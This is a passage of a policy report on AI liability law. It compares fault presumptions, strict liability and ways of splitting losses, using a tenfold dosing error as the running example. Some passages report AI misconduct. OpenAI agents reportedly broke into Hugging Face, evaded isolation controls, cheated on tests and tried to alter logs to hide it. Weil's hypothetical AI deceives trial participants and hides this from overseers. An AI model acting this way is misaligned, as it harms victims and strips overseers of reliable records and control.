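California has adopted a smaller change that leaves the burden of proof in place. LegiScan's *CA AB316* records that the Assembly approved the final version of the bill by 78 votes to 0 and that it became law on 13 October 2025. The law, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the dosing case, this would apply to the developer, the firm and the clinic.

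TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. According to an analysis by California's Senate Judiciary Committee, they feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, deals with this by expressly allowing defendants to present all three kinds of evidence.

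In the dosing case, the developer could still argue that the clinician mistyped the patient's details or that the firm should have set a dose limit. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. That last argument comes close to blaming the AI's autonomy, so a well-advised defendant may have to do little more than reword its defence.

The committee confirmed in its analysis that the patient would still have to prove every element of the claim. It knew of no defendant who had won with the defence. It cited a failed attempt from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The law firm Baker Botts concludes that AB 316 makes explicit what courts would probably have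 decided anyway.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would help developers much more. It would give them immunity from civil liability for errors that occur when a licensed professional uses their AI product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer must publish, before deployment, a model card describing the training data sources, test methods, performance and limitations, and a model specification that includes the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gives a written reason. It must also tell professionals clearly how the product is known to fail.

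The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer that releases a new version or discovers a serious new kind of failure has 30 days to update its documents. If missing that deadline causes later harm, the developer loses its immunity for that harm.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis's office denies that this is blanket immunity. Lummis argues that disclosure lets professionals choose their tools sensibly and that they should remain responsible for the advice they give.

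The bill would cover a case like the tenfold dose, since the clinician is a licensed professional and the patient is the client. The patient could no longer recover from the developer just by proving that it skipped a test any reasonable developer would have run. The patient would probably have to prove recklessness, though the bill doesn't specify who carries that burden. The bill also counts a company that markets an AI product under its own name as a developer. If the software firm published its own documents, it could claim immunity too, and the patient might have a claim only against the clinic.

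The bill also rewards developers for describing a problem, even if they don't fix it. If clinics reported decimal errors in March and the developer documented them in April, it could still be immune from liability for an overdose in September unless leaving the flaw in place was reckless. But people outside the immunity, such as someone who took medical advice directly from a chatbot, could use the published documents as evidence against the developer.

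The RISE Act has made no visible progress. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action since its introduction on 12 June 2025. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as currently in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025.

California legislators considered a bill, SB 813, that would have had courts presume a developer was not liable if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified its model. The claimant could have rebutted the presumption. The bill was in the state Senate's Appropriations Committee in June 2025, according to the Judiciary Committee's analysis.

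### How often does harm mean carelessness?

The best argument for leaving the burden of proof on the injured person is that developers' carelessness may cause only a small share of harmful outputs. If so, a presumption of fault triggered by harm alone would usually be wrong, and reaching the right result would depend on how reliably careful developers could rebut it.

The earlier example of 100 dosing errors assumed that developer carelessness caused 30 percent of them. Suppose instead that 1,000 harmful outputs lead to claims, and developer carelessness caused only 50 of them. If careful developers clear themselves 90 percent of the time, they still pay in 95 cases. If careless developers clear themselves 20 percent of the time, as before, they pay in 40. So in about 70 percent of the cases where a developer pays, it had taken reasonable care.

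If claimants can again prove carelessness in only a fifth of the careless cases under the ordinary rule, that rule gives the wrong result in 40 cases, all because careless developers escape liability. The presumption gives the wrong result in 105 cases, because 95 careful developers pay and 10 careless ones escape.

More generally, let *p* be the base rate of carelessness and *d* the extra share of careless developers that the presumption catches. In this example, *d* is 60 percent, because the presumption catches 80 percent of careless developers and the ordinary rule catches 20 percent. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the presumption does better only when the share of careful developers who clear themselves is above 1 − *pd*/(1 − *p*).

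| Harmful outputs caused by carelessness | Share of careful developers who must clear themselves |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 5% | 97% |
| 1% | 99.4% |

Courts might clear 74 percent of careful developers if developers keep good records, but 97 percent seems unrealistic while the standard of care is unsettled. If a careful developer has only a 60 percent chance of clearing itself, as in the example of the ten omissions, the presumption does better only if carelessness causes more than 40 percent of harmful outputs.

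The result changes if the presumption applies only after the patient shows that the model repeats the error on the same chart while comparable models get it right. If patients could show this in 80 percent of the careless cases and 4 percent of the others, the presumption would apply to 40 careless cases and 38 careful ones. The developer would have been careless in 51 percent of those cases, compared with 5 percent of all cases.

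Supporters of the ordinary rule can answer that a patient with such good evidence may not need a presumption. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is harder in the dosing case because the developer's model, the firm's software and the clinician all affected the dose.

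### When the proof is out of reach

The ordinary rule also leads to mistakes, but they are less visible because many victims never sue. In the example, careless developers escaped liability in 40 of the 50 cases in which they had caused harm, and the injured people bore the losses. Civil courts generally decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, which treats a mistake against the claimant as seriously as one against the defendant. Defenders of the ordinary rule therefore need to show more than that a presumption would sometimes punish careful companies.

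How often the ordinary rule fails depends on what claimants can prove. If they could prove carelessness in 45 of the 50 cases, the rule would produce only five wrong results, and a presumption would be very unlikely to improve on that. The ordinary rule therefore works fairly well against the clinic, whose records the patient can get and an expert can judge, but the patient may have no comparable evidence against the developer.

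The Hugging Face break-in shows how an AI system can make this problem worse. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in compromising Hugging Face, Liu reports. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by attempting to interfere with logs. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, but preserving documents won't restore a log that an agent has already altered. If the original log held the only proof of carelessness, the victim would lose under the ordinary rule because the developer's own system had destroyed the evidence.

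## The case for strict liability instead of a presumption of fault

Under strict liability, the patient in the dosing case would not need to know how the developer tested its model, and the developer could not win by producing good test records. The developer would also gain nothing if its own agents had altered the only log that proved its carelessness, because liability would not depend on carelessness. Support for strict liability grew after the agent break-ins of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the rule for tiger owners, who in many places must pay anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions they took.

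### What a presumption leaves in place

A presumption of fault changes who has to prove reasonable care, but both sides still have to argue about it. In the earlier example, a careful developer spent $400,000 arguing that it had taken reasonable care in a case worth $1,000,000, and the patient would need an expert to respond to the developer's expert.

The developer may also rebut the presumption too easily. If every developer tests its model on only 300 patient charts, an American court might well accept that practice as reasonable, even though a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 1 percent.

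Even a demanding standard of care leaves some victims without compensation from the developer. In the example of 100 tenfold errors, reasonable testing would have prevented 30. A presumption of fault that always gave the right result would therefore make developers pay 30 patients and leave the other 70 to sue someone else or bear the loss. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. If so, some people will be harmed even when developers are careful, and a fault rule will not make those developers compensate them.

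European critics have made similar arguments against the proposed AI Liability Directive. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, consider its disclosure rules and presumption of causation insufficient, because language models behave unpredictably and people increasingly rely on autonomous agents for complex tasks. They think the risks inherent in AI could justify moving EU law towards strict liability. Unpredictability hurts claimants under a fault rule, since a company isn't careless for failing to prevent something nobody could foresee. But making the company pay anyway needs a further reason, such as that it profits from the model and can spread the cost across its customers, while the patient can't.

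The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee requested a study of the same problem, Bertolini (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, which gives Bertolini's views and not the Parliament's. Bertolini thinks the directive's presumption of causation would have helped claimants little because they would have had to prove so much to get it. Bertolini ranks four options from best to worst: strict liability for high-risk systems, a clearer fault rule for those systems, withdrawing the directive (which the Commission has since done), and keeping it unchanged.

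Bertolini would make a single operator liable for each high-risk system, namely whoever controls it and benefits economically from its use. The operator could recover money from others in the supply chain. In the dosing case, that operator might be the clinic. The patient would not have to find out whether the model, the firm's software or the clinician caused the error, because the clinic would be liable for the first two under strict liability and for its own clinician under ordinary negligence law. Bertolini expects strict liability to make disclosure and presumptions "largely redundant", which seems right for the patient under this rule. The clinic would still need the evidence to recover from the developer.

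### Weil's argument for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes a more ambitious case, which focuses more on preventing harm than on compensating for it. He argues that a developer that releases a risky model earns the revenue while strangers bear part of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates it. A tax works for carbon emissions because each tonne adds a roughly known amount of harm, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. With AI, nobody can say in advance how much risk a developer's decision adds, but people can often trace harm to a system and the companies behind it. Weil therefore wants the law to charge for the harm after it happens.

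Negligence law makes a developer pay for only some of the harm its systems cause. A developer that takes every well-established precaution owes nothing, even though, as Weil points out, nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the remaining harm too, which would give it a reason to look for new precautions. Weil also expects courts to find strict liability easier to apply, since they would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

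Compensation can't work for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay a judgment bigger than everything it owns. It pays nothing for any harm beyond that. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters.

Weil's solution is for courts to add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been far worse. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, costing each of them $100,000. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk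 was $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Those punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that American courts dislike high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness, but argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. They could drop the malice requirement. The multiple is harder to change because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, and states can't override a constitutional limit.

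The proposal also depends on smaller failures happening first. If the developer in the example had expected only a 10 percent chance that a failure like this would reach a court, it would have expected to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk worth $2 billion, unless courts multiplied the award by ten. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if smaller failures are unlikely to come first. In the comments on a forum post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that developers might eliminate the small, visible failures without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He answers that the award should depend heavily on how closely the two are linked, so that a developer would owe more if preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

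Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, which would partly address the problem of defendants who cannot pay the damages they owe. A developer that could not find an insurer or raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model.

The patient in the dosing example would probably get no punitive damages, because a misplaced decimal point doesn't suggest that the model has hidden aims or might cause a trillion-dollar disaster. The patient would benefit only from not having to prove fault to recover the $1,000,000.

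### Two bills and a proposal from Sam Altman

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for American states from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It declares the development, training and release of the most advanced models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

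- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The bill covers developers that have used more than a set amount of computing power in a training run. The suggested threshold is 10²⁶ operations. All covered developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, and could seek contribution from one another. Deployers and users would be exempt from the bill, though not from other law, and developers could not use contracts to make deployers or users cover liabilities under the bill.

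A single overdose falls far below these thresholds, but deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. If decimal errors seriously injured 499 people in a year, each would have to rely on existing law, but one more injury could make the developer strictly liable to all 500. A patient injured in January might not know until December which rule applied, and would need evidence of hundreds of other people's injuries to prove that the developer was strictly liable.

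Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would classify chatbots as consumer products and could make providers liable even if they "exercised all reasonable care". The bill covers both general-purpose and companion chatbots, and applies to businesses that distribute them as well as to developers. Injured users could sue for their actual damages, legal fees and court costs. Its sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and it was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in mid-November. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would give companies a defence if they had made reasonable efforts to prevent specified harmful conduct.

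The duty in A5607 is to prevent injury to "a user". The Florida pastor who sued OpenAI used ChatGPT himself, so his claim would fit that wording well. The patient in the dosing case never used the assistant, and the developer would argue that only the clinician was a user.

Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The reported proposal doesn't specify whether these companies would be liable without fault.

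That omission matters a lot in a case like Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got around controls meant to isolate them, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Under a fault rule, the parties would argue about whether those controls were good enough, whereas strict liability would make OpenAI pay for the damage either way. Strict liability would also differ sharply from OpenAI's earlier position. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that the company backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally.

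### The tenfold dose under each rule

Suppose the patient sues only the developer, and strict liability covers any injury that a wrong answer from its model causes.

| What happened | Ordinary rule | Presumption of fault | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer was careless, but only its own files show it | Patient probably loses | Patient probably wins | Patient wins |
| The developer was careful and can prove it | Patient loses | Patient loses | Patient wins |
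| The developer was careful but kept no records | Patient loses | Patient wins | Patient wins |
| The model and the clinician are equally likely to have caused the error | Patient loses | Patient loses | Patient loses |

The main difference between a presumption of fault and strict liability is that a careful developer with good records can avoid paying under the presumption. This difference shrinks as the presumption becomes harder to rebut. In the example of 100 errors, developers paid in 31 cases when 90 percent of the careful ones and 20 percent of the careless ones could rebut it. If only 10 percent of each group could, developers would pay in 90 cases, compared with 100 under strict liability. A statute would come close to strict liability if it required a developer to explain why its model gave the wrong answer, much as Japan's law on car accidents requires proof that the car did not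 malfunction.

The cost of a defence can also turn a presumption of fault into strict liability in practice. If rebutting the presumption costs $400,000, a developer facing a $1,000,000 claim saves money on average by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 40 percent. For a $200,000 claim, even a certain win would cost more than paying, so a small developer facing only one such claim would probably pay even if it was not at fault.

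If developers can still afford to use the defence, it determines who bears the harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. A developer that proves it took reasonable care leaves the patient to pursue the firm. Under strict liability, the developer would pay the patient and then try to recover some of the money from the firm. The defence also gives developers a reason to keep good records, because those records can save them $1,000,000. Under strict liability, a careful developer can reduce what it pays only by causing less harm.

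### Which activities should the rule cover?

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes these as uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when done carefully. Training a frontier model fits that description better than using one does, since few companies train such models. But a model that can attack a power grid can also summarise a lease, and it's hard to see why an error in that summary should fall under the same rule as blasting.

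Legislators can draw the boundary themselves, but each method has problems. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but excludes smaller models that are just as dangerous. A threshold based on capability avoids that problem but needs a reliable test. The ARCH Act uses both. Its exemptions and open-weight rule also refer to a "high-capability AI model" without separately defining the term. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* similarly criticizes an OpenAI policy blueprint because its liability provisions depend on an undefined "severe risk".

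The law must also define which harms the developer pays for. Suppose the dosing assistant recommends the correct 5 milligrams, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted. The recommendation led to the injury, but few people would want the developer to pay. Hacker avoids part of this problem by reserving strict liability for systems that are not supposed to harm anyone, but a dosing system falls into that group. The law would therefore still need to require proof that the recommendation was wrong, which brings back some of the argument about defects. An error is easy to prove when the dose is ten times too high, but much harder when two doctors would disagree about the right dose.

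### Proof of causation

Strict liability makes causation simpler to prove because the patient no longer has to connect the overdose to a missed precaution. The patient only has to show that the model produced the wrong figure and that the figure led to the injury.

Even proving causation can be difficult. If the clinic's logs are missing, the patient may be unable to show that the model, and not the clinician, introduced the error. Victims of a break-in may not know whose agent was responsible. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its agents had breached Hugging Face until nearly a week afterwards, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If OpenAI had never found out or had kept quiet, strict liability might not have helped Hugging Face. A statute could presume causation as well, but developers might then have to pay for harm that other companies' models caused.

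### Where the positions disagree

The choice between strict liability, a presumption of fault, a conditional presumption and the ordinary rule depends on who should bear the loss when the developer, the software firm and the clinic all contributed to it, and on whether a presumption would bring out evidence about the model that claimants can't otherwise get. It also depends on whether developers would respond by making their models safer or mainly by improving their paperwork, and on whether the added liability would keep useful AI products off the market.

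## How the loss is divided among developer, deployer and user

Suppose the patient in the dosing case proves that all three parties were careless. The developer skipped a test of dose calculations, the software firm set no dose ceiling, and the clinician didn't check the figure. The jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to the developer, 70 percent to the firm and 10 percent to the clinic. The patient did nothing wrong, and nobody can say which part of the $1,000,000 injury came from which mistake. The firm is insolvent and uninsured, so someone else has to bear its $700,000 share.

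### Four ways to deal with an insolvent firm

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The developer pays $200,000, the clinic pays $100,000, and the patient does not recover the other $700,000.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1,000,000 from the developer. The developer then has a right of contribution, which lets a party that paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. It recovers $100,000 from the clinic and nothing from the firm, so it bears $900,000. If the patient collects from the clinic instead, the clinic recovers $200,000 from the developer and bears $800,000, although it was only 10 percent at fault.

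Some American states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50 or 51 percent. With a 51 percent threshold, only the firm qualifies, and it can't pay, so the patient again gets $300,000. Under the same rule, raising a developer's share of the fault from 50 to 51 percent would double what it owes, from $500,000 to the full $1 million.

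A court can also reallocate the insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The developer was twice as much at fault as the clinic, so it covers two-thirds of the unpaid $700,000.

| Rule | Patient receives | Developer finally bears | Clinic finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, patient collects from developer | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
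| Joint and several, patient collects from clinic | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint and several only from 51% | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Reallocation of the firm's share | $1,000,000 | $666,667 | $333,333 |

Reallocation is well established in American law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which the solvent parties were 10 and 40 percent at fault. The court refused to split the shortfall equally and raised their shares to 20 and 80 percent. So a state can combine the two rules, letting the patient collect from whoever has money and then making the solvent parties divide the shortfall in proportion to their fault. An injured person who was partly at fault may have to absorb some of the shortfall too, as a driver did in another California case that year.

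The case for several liability is that a developer should pay for what it did wrong and not for a customer's bankruptcy. But that rule leaves the risk of bankruptcy with the patient, who had no say in the matter, while the developer chose to sell to the firm and could have required it to carry insurance. Reallocation still makes the developer pay more than three times its share, but it seems the fairest of the four rules because the patient recovers everything and the final division doesn't depend on whom the patient sues first.

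### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, a model bill for American states, covers only large-scale harm and exempts deployers and users. The institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would cover even a single overdose, and it does not exempt deployers or users. It classifies the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a model is defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm is jointly and severally liable.

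The bill defines a deployer to include anyone who uses a model, so the clinic could owe the patient the full $1,000,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) states in its summary that liability falls only on frontier developers, but a few lines later it lists deployers among those who can be jointly and severally liable. The bill's text supports the second statement.

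Courts would divide the loss among the defendants according to how much each caused the harm and contributed to the defect, what each knew about the model's behaviour and risks, and how close each defendant's actions were to the harm. Knowledge would usually count against the developer, and closeness to the harm would count against the clinic. The bill doesn't specify who bears an insolvent party's share.

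It does shift the burden of proof on one issue. A developer can avoid being treated as the manufacturer if someone else substantially altered the model, but it must prove that the alteration happened and was the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt engineering don't count as substantial alterations, and neither does any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. The developer therefore couldn't use the firm's dosing instructions as a defense. The patient must still prove that the model was defective. Requiring the developer to prove alteration is sensible because it has the original model to compare with the altered one, although it may need the firm's copy to do so.

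### How the AI LEAD Act treats deployers

The U.S. Congress's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is much more lenient toward deployers. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer from the suit at its request, provided that the developer is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay. If the developer cannot be held liable, for instance because it is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be liable in its place. The deployer may then seek reimbursement from the developer, though it would recover little from a bankrupt company.

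The bill gives two very different results in the dosing case, depending on how a court classifies the firm. If the firm is only a deployer, leaving out a dose ceiling is probably neither a modification nor a misuse, at least if the developer sold the model for medical work. The firm would then be out of the federal suit despite being 70 percent at fault, and it's unclear whether the jury could still assign it a share.

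But the firm designed and coded the dosing assistant, which is itself an AI system, so it may count as a developer too. The clinic would then be the deployer, since the bill's definition includes anyone who uses a system commercially. Because the firm is insolvent, the clinic might be liable for the firm's share as well as its own.

The bill's rule on joint fault is also confusing. If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, each is jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability ordinarily covers the whole loss, so the phrase nearly contradicts itself. With the shares above, a developer would argue that it owed $200,000, and the patient would argue that it owed $1,000,000. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development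 (AI LEAD) Act*, doesn't mention that liability is limited to a portion of the harm. Congress still has time to fix the wording, because the latest action on the bill was to refer it to committee on the day it was introduced, according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*.

### Colorado's relative-fault rule

Colorado has enacted a rule for dividing fault in AI cases, but it covers only discrimination. Senate Bill 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's earlier AI Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

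If an automated tool materially influences a decision, such as whether to hire someone, and the decision breaks state discrimination law, the court must assign the developer and deployer their relative shares of the fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The section's heading includes the words "no joint and several liability", but under its text the section just doesn't create any beyond what existing law already permits.

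The dosing patient's claim would instead fall under Colorado's general statute on injuries, Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*. Unless the defendants conspired, each pays no more than its own percentage of the fault, so the patient would get $300,000. The jury can also assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit if a defendant gives notice, normally within 90 days. A developer could therefore blame the bankrupt firm with nobody in court to defend it. Each percentage point of fault the jury moved from the developer to the firm would cost the patient $10,000.

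### Contracts that push the loss downstream

An existing contract between the parties may change how the loss is divided under a statute. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. A developer can do this through an indemnity, in which the smaller company promises to cover the developer's liability.

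Suppose the firm can pay after all, but its contract requires it to indemnify the developer. The firm then also pays the developer's $200,000 share, which brings its total to $900,000, and the developer pays nothing for the test it skipped. The patient still gets $1,000,000. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a contract divides the loss between the companies but doesn't allocate anything to the person harmed.

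The contract can still indirectly reduce what the patient recovers. A firm with $800,000 of insurance and no other assets could pay its own $700,000 share. If it also had to cover the developer's $200,000, the claims would exceed its insurance by $100,000, and the developer would compete with the patient for the same money. If the firm has nothing, as in the main example, the indemnity is worthless to the developer.

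The model bill would void any clause that requires another party in the supply chain to indemnify the developer for liability under the bill, but it would let developers indemnify their customers. Colorado's law voids indemnities in both directions for a company's own discriminatory acts, with an exception for developers whose customers used the tool in an unintended way, and lets companies keep their insurance. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of the indemnity provision. The AI LEAD Act's contract restrictions ban terms that "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability but don't mention indemnities. A developer could therefore argue that the Act allows an indemnity because it only changes who finally pays.

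Nguyen and colleagues regard the division of the loss between developer and deployer as mainly a matter for contracts, because both are probably corporations that can negotiate. This view is reasonable for their example of Microsoft building a chatbot on an OpenAI model, but much less convincing for a small health-software firm that has to accept a developer's standard terms.

### Pearson's shield for users

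By contrast, Pearson's *Whodunit?* proposes protecting end users from liability when their negligence leads an AI system to cause harm. The claimant would have to prove recklessness, meaning that the user had thought of the risk and ignored it.

The claimant could overcome the shield by showing that the user had technical expertise in AI, had already seen the same model do similar harm, or had deliberately chosen a model that was obviously designed to be dangerous. Otherwise, liability would pass to the model's developer or, if a different company marketed the model, to that company. Pearson reasons that the marketing company can avoid accidents most cheaply because it can teach customers how to use the product.

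In the dosing case, the shield would reduce what the patient recovers. If the clinic counts as an end user, its 10 percent would move to the firm that marketed the assistant, which has no money. Under several liability, the patient would then receive only the developer's $200,000. Pearson's reason for the shield, protecting people who can't be expected to understand AI, is also weak here, because a clinician can notice a tenfold dose without understanding a language model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) offers a better way to divide responsibility. Users know most about how they will use a system and what could follow if it fails, but may know nothing about weaknesses that arose further up the supply chain. On that view, the clinic should be liable for the missing check but not for the decimal error.

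Pearson also gives companies what the comment calls an "easy out". A company could require every user to complete a tutorial on the model's dangers, and the users' knowledge of those dangers would defeat the shield. This might lead to better training, but it might also lead to a ten-minute video meant mainly to make customers liable again.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

All these rules require a judge or jury to choose percentages. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on how people choose them when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, an online research platform. Each acted as a juror in two of four invented cases, which produced 398 records.

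In one of the four cases, a scammer used a cloned voice to stage a fake kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney disease followed a friend's diet advice. In the third, a chatbot leaked an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded, and in the fourth, an AI agent deleted a shop's records from a shared server. The victim lost $100,000 in each case. Before starting, participants learned that fault requires a lack of care, a causal link and foreseeable harm.

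The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, the user and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned legal rules for turning percentages of fault into money and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed what each party would owe. A randomly chosen third of the participants saw only rules without thresholds, and the rest saw one rule with a threshold.

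Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36 percent) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Participants did so more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. The AI received some fault in about 40 percent of the records for the leaked-novel case, but in under 10 percent of those for the diet case. Whether participants blamed the AI had little relation to how human they considered the AI systems they used.

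The researchers then looked at how participants reassigned the AI's share of the blame when they could no longer blame the AI. Three participants had first divided the fault for the leaked novel identically, with 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI, but their second answers differed considerably. The last column shows what the victim would receive under several liability if the user had no money.

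| What happened to the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 |
| All three took some, in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 |
| The victim and user took more than all of it | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 |

A 51 percent threshold for joint and several liability would widen the gap. The first victim could collect $90,000 from the deployer, while the other two would still get $47,000 and $30,000.

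Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the victim or the user, instead of the deployer, is blamed for the AI's fault. If the deployer should have absorbed all of that fault, leakage occurred in 71 of 97 records (73 percent). The blame shifted only to the user in 31 records, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. If a proportional split counts as neutral, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 records (27 percent). The lower figure is the better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because the higher one assumes that the deployer should answer for everything the AI did, which is disputed.

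Telling participants about the thresholds made little difference. The researchers tested two thresholds for joint and several liability, one met when a defendant has any fault and one met at 51 percent, and two rules that leave victims with nothing, one if they have any fault and one if they have 50 percent or more. They expected participants to adjust their percentages to help the victim. The estimated effects ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Across all four together, telling participants about the threshold increased verdicts on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

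Of the 258 records from participants who saw a threshold, only 10 crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. None of the participants who crossed it and gave reasons mentioned the rule or the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10 percent to exactly 51 after assuming that the deployer had assured the user the manuscript was safe, which was not in the case description. Another lowered the victim's share from 50 percent to 49 and repeated their previous explanation almost word for word.

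Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some kinds of pollution, and that the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage. Their rule would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't help when blame shifts to the victim.

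In every scenario, one company both developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment provides no evidence on how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate software firm. That is its most important limit for the dosing case. The participants also read one-paragraph summaries alone at home, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. The sample was too small to rule out a substantial effect from the 51 percent threshold, since the confidence interval for that effect reached almost 15 points. Real jurors also may never learn the effect of their percentages, because Colorado's general statute forbids telling a jury how its division of fault among the defendants will affect what they pay.

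Another result suggests caution about any rule that relies on exact percentages. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When those answers made one party look worse than another, participants assigned that party at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons. But when the answers for two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37 percent of the time. People seem fairly good at ranking the parties but poor at quantifying the difference. In the dosing case, ten points is worth $100,000 under several liability, and much more near a threshold.

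### What a presumption against one party does to the shares

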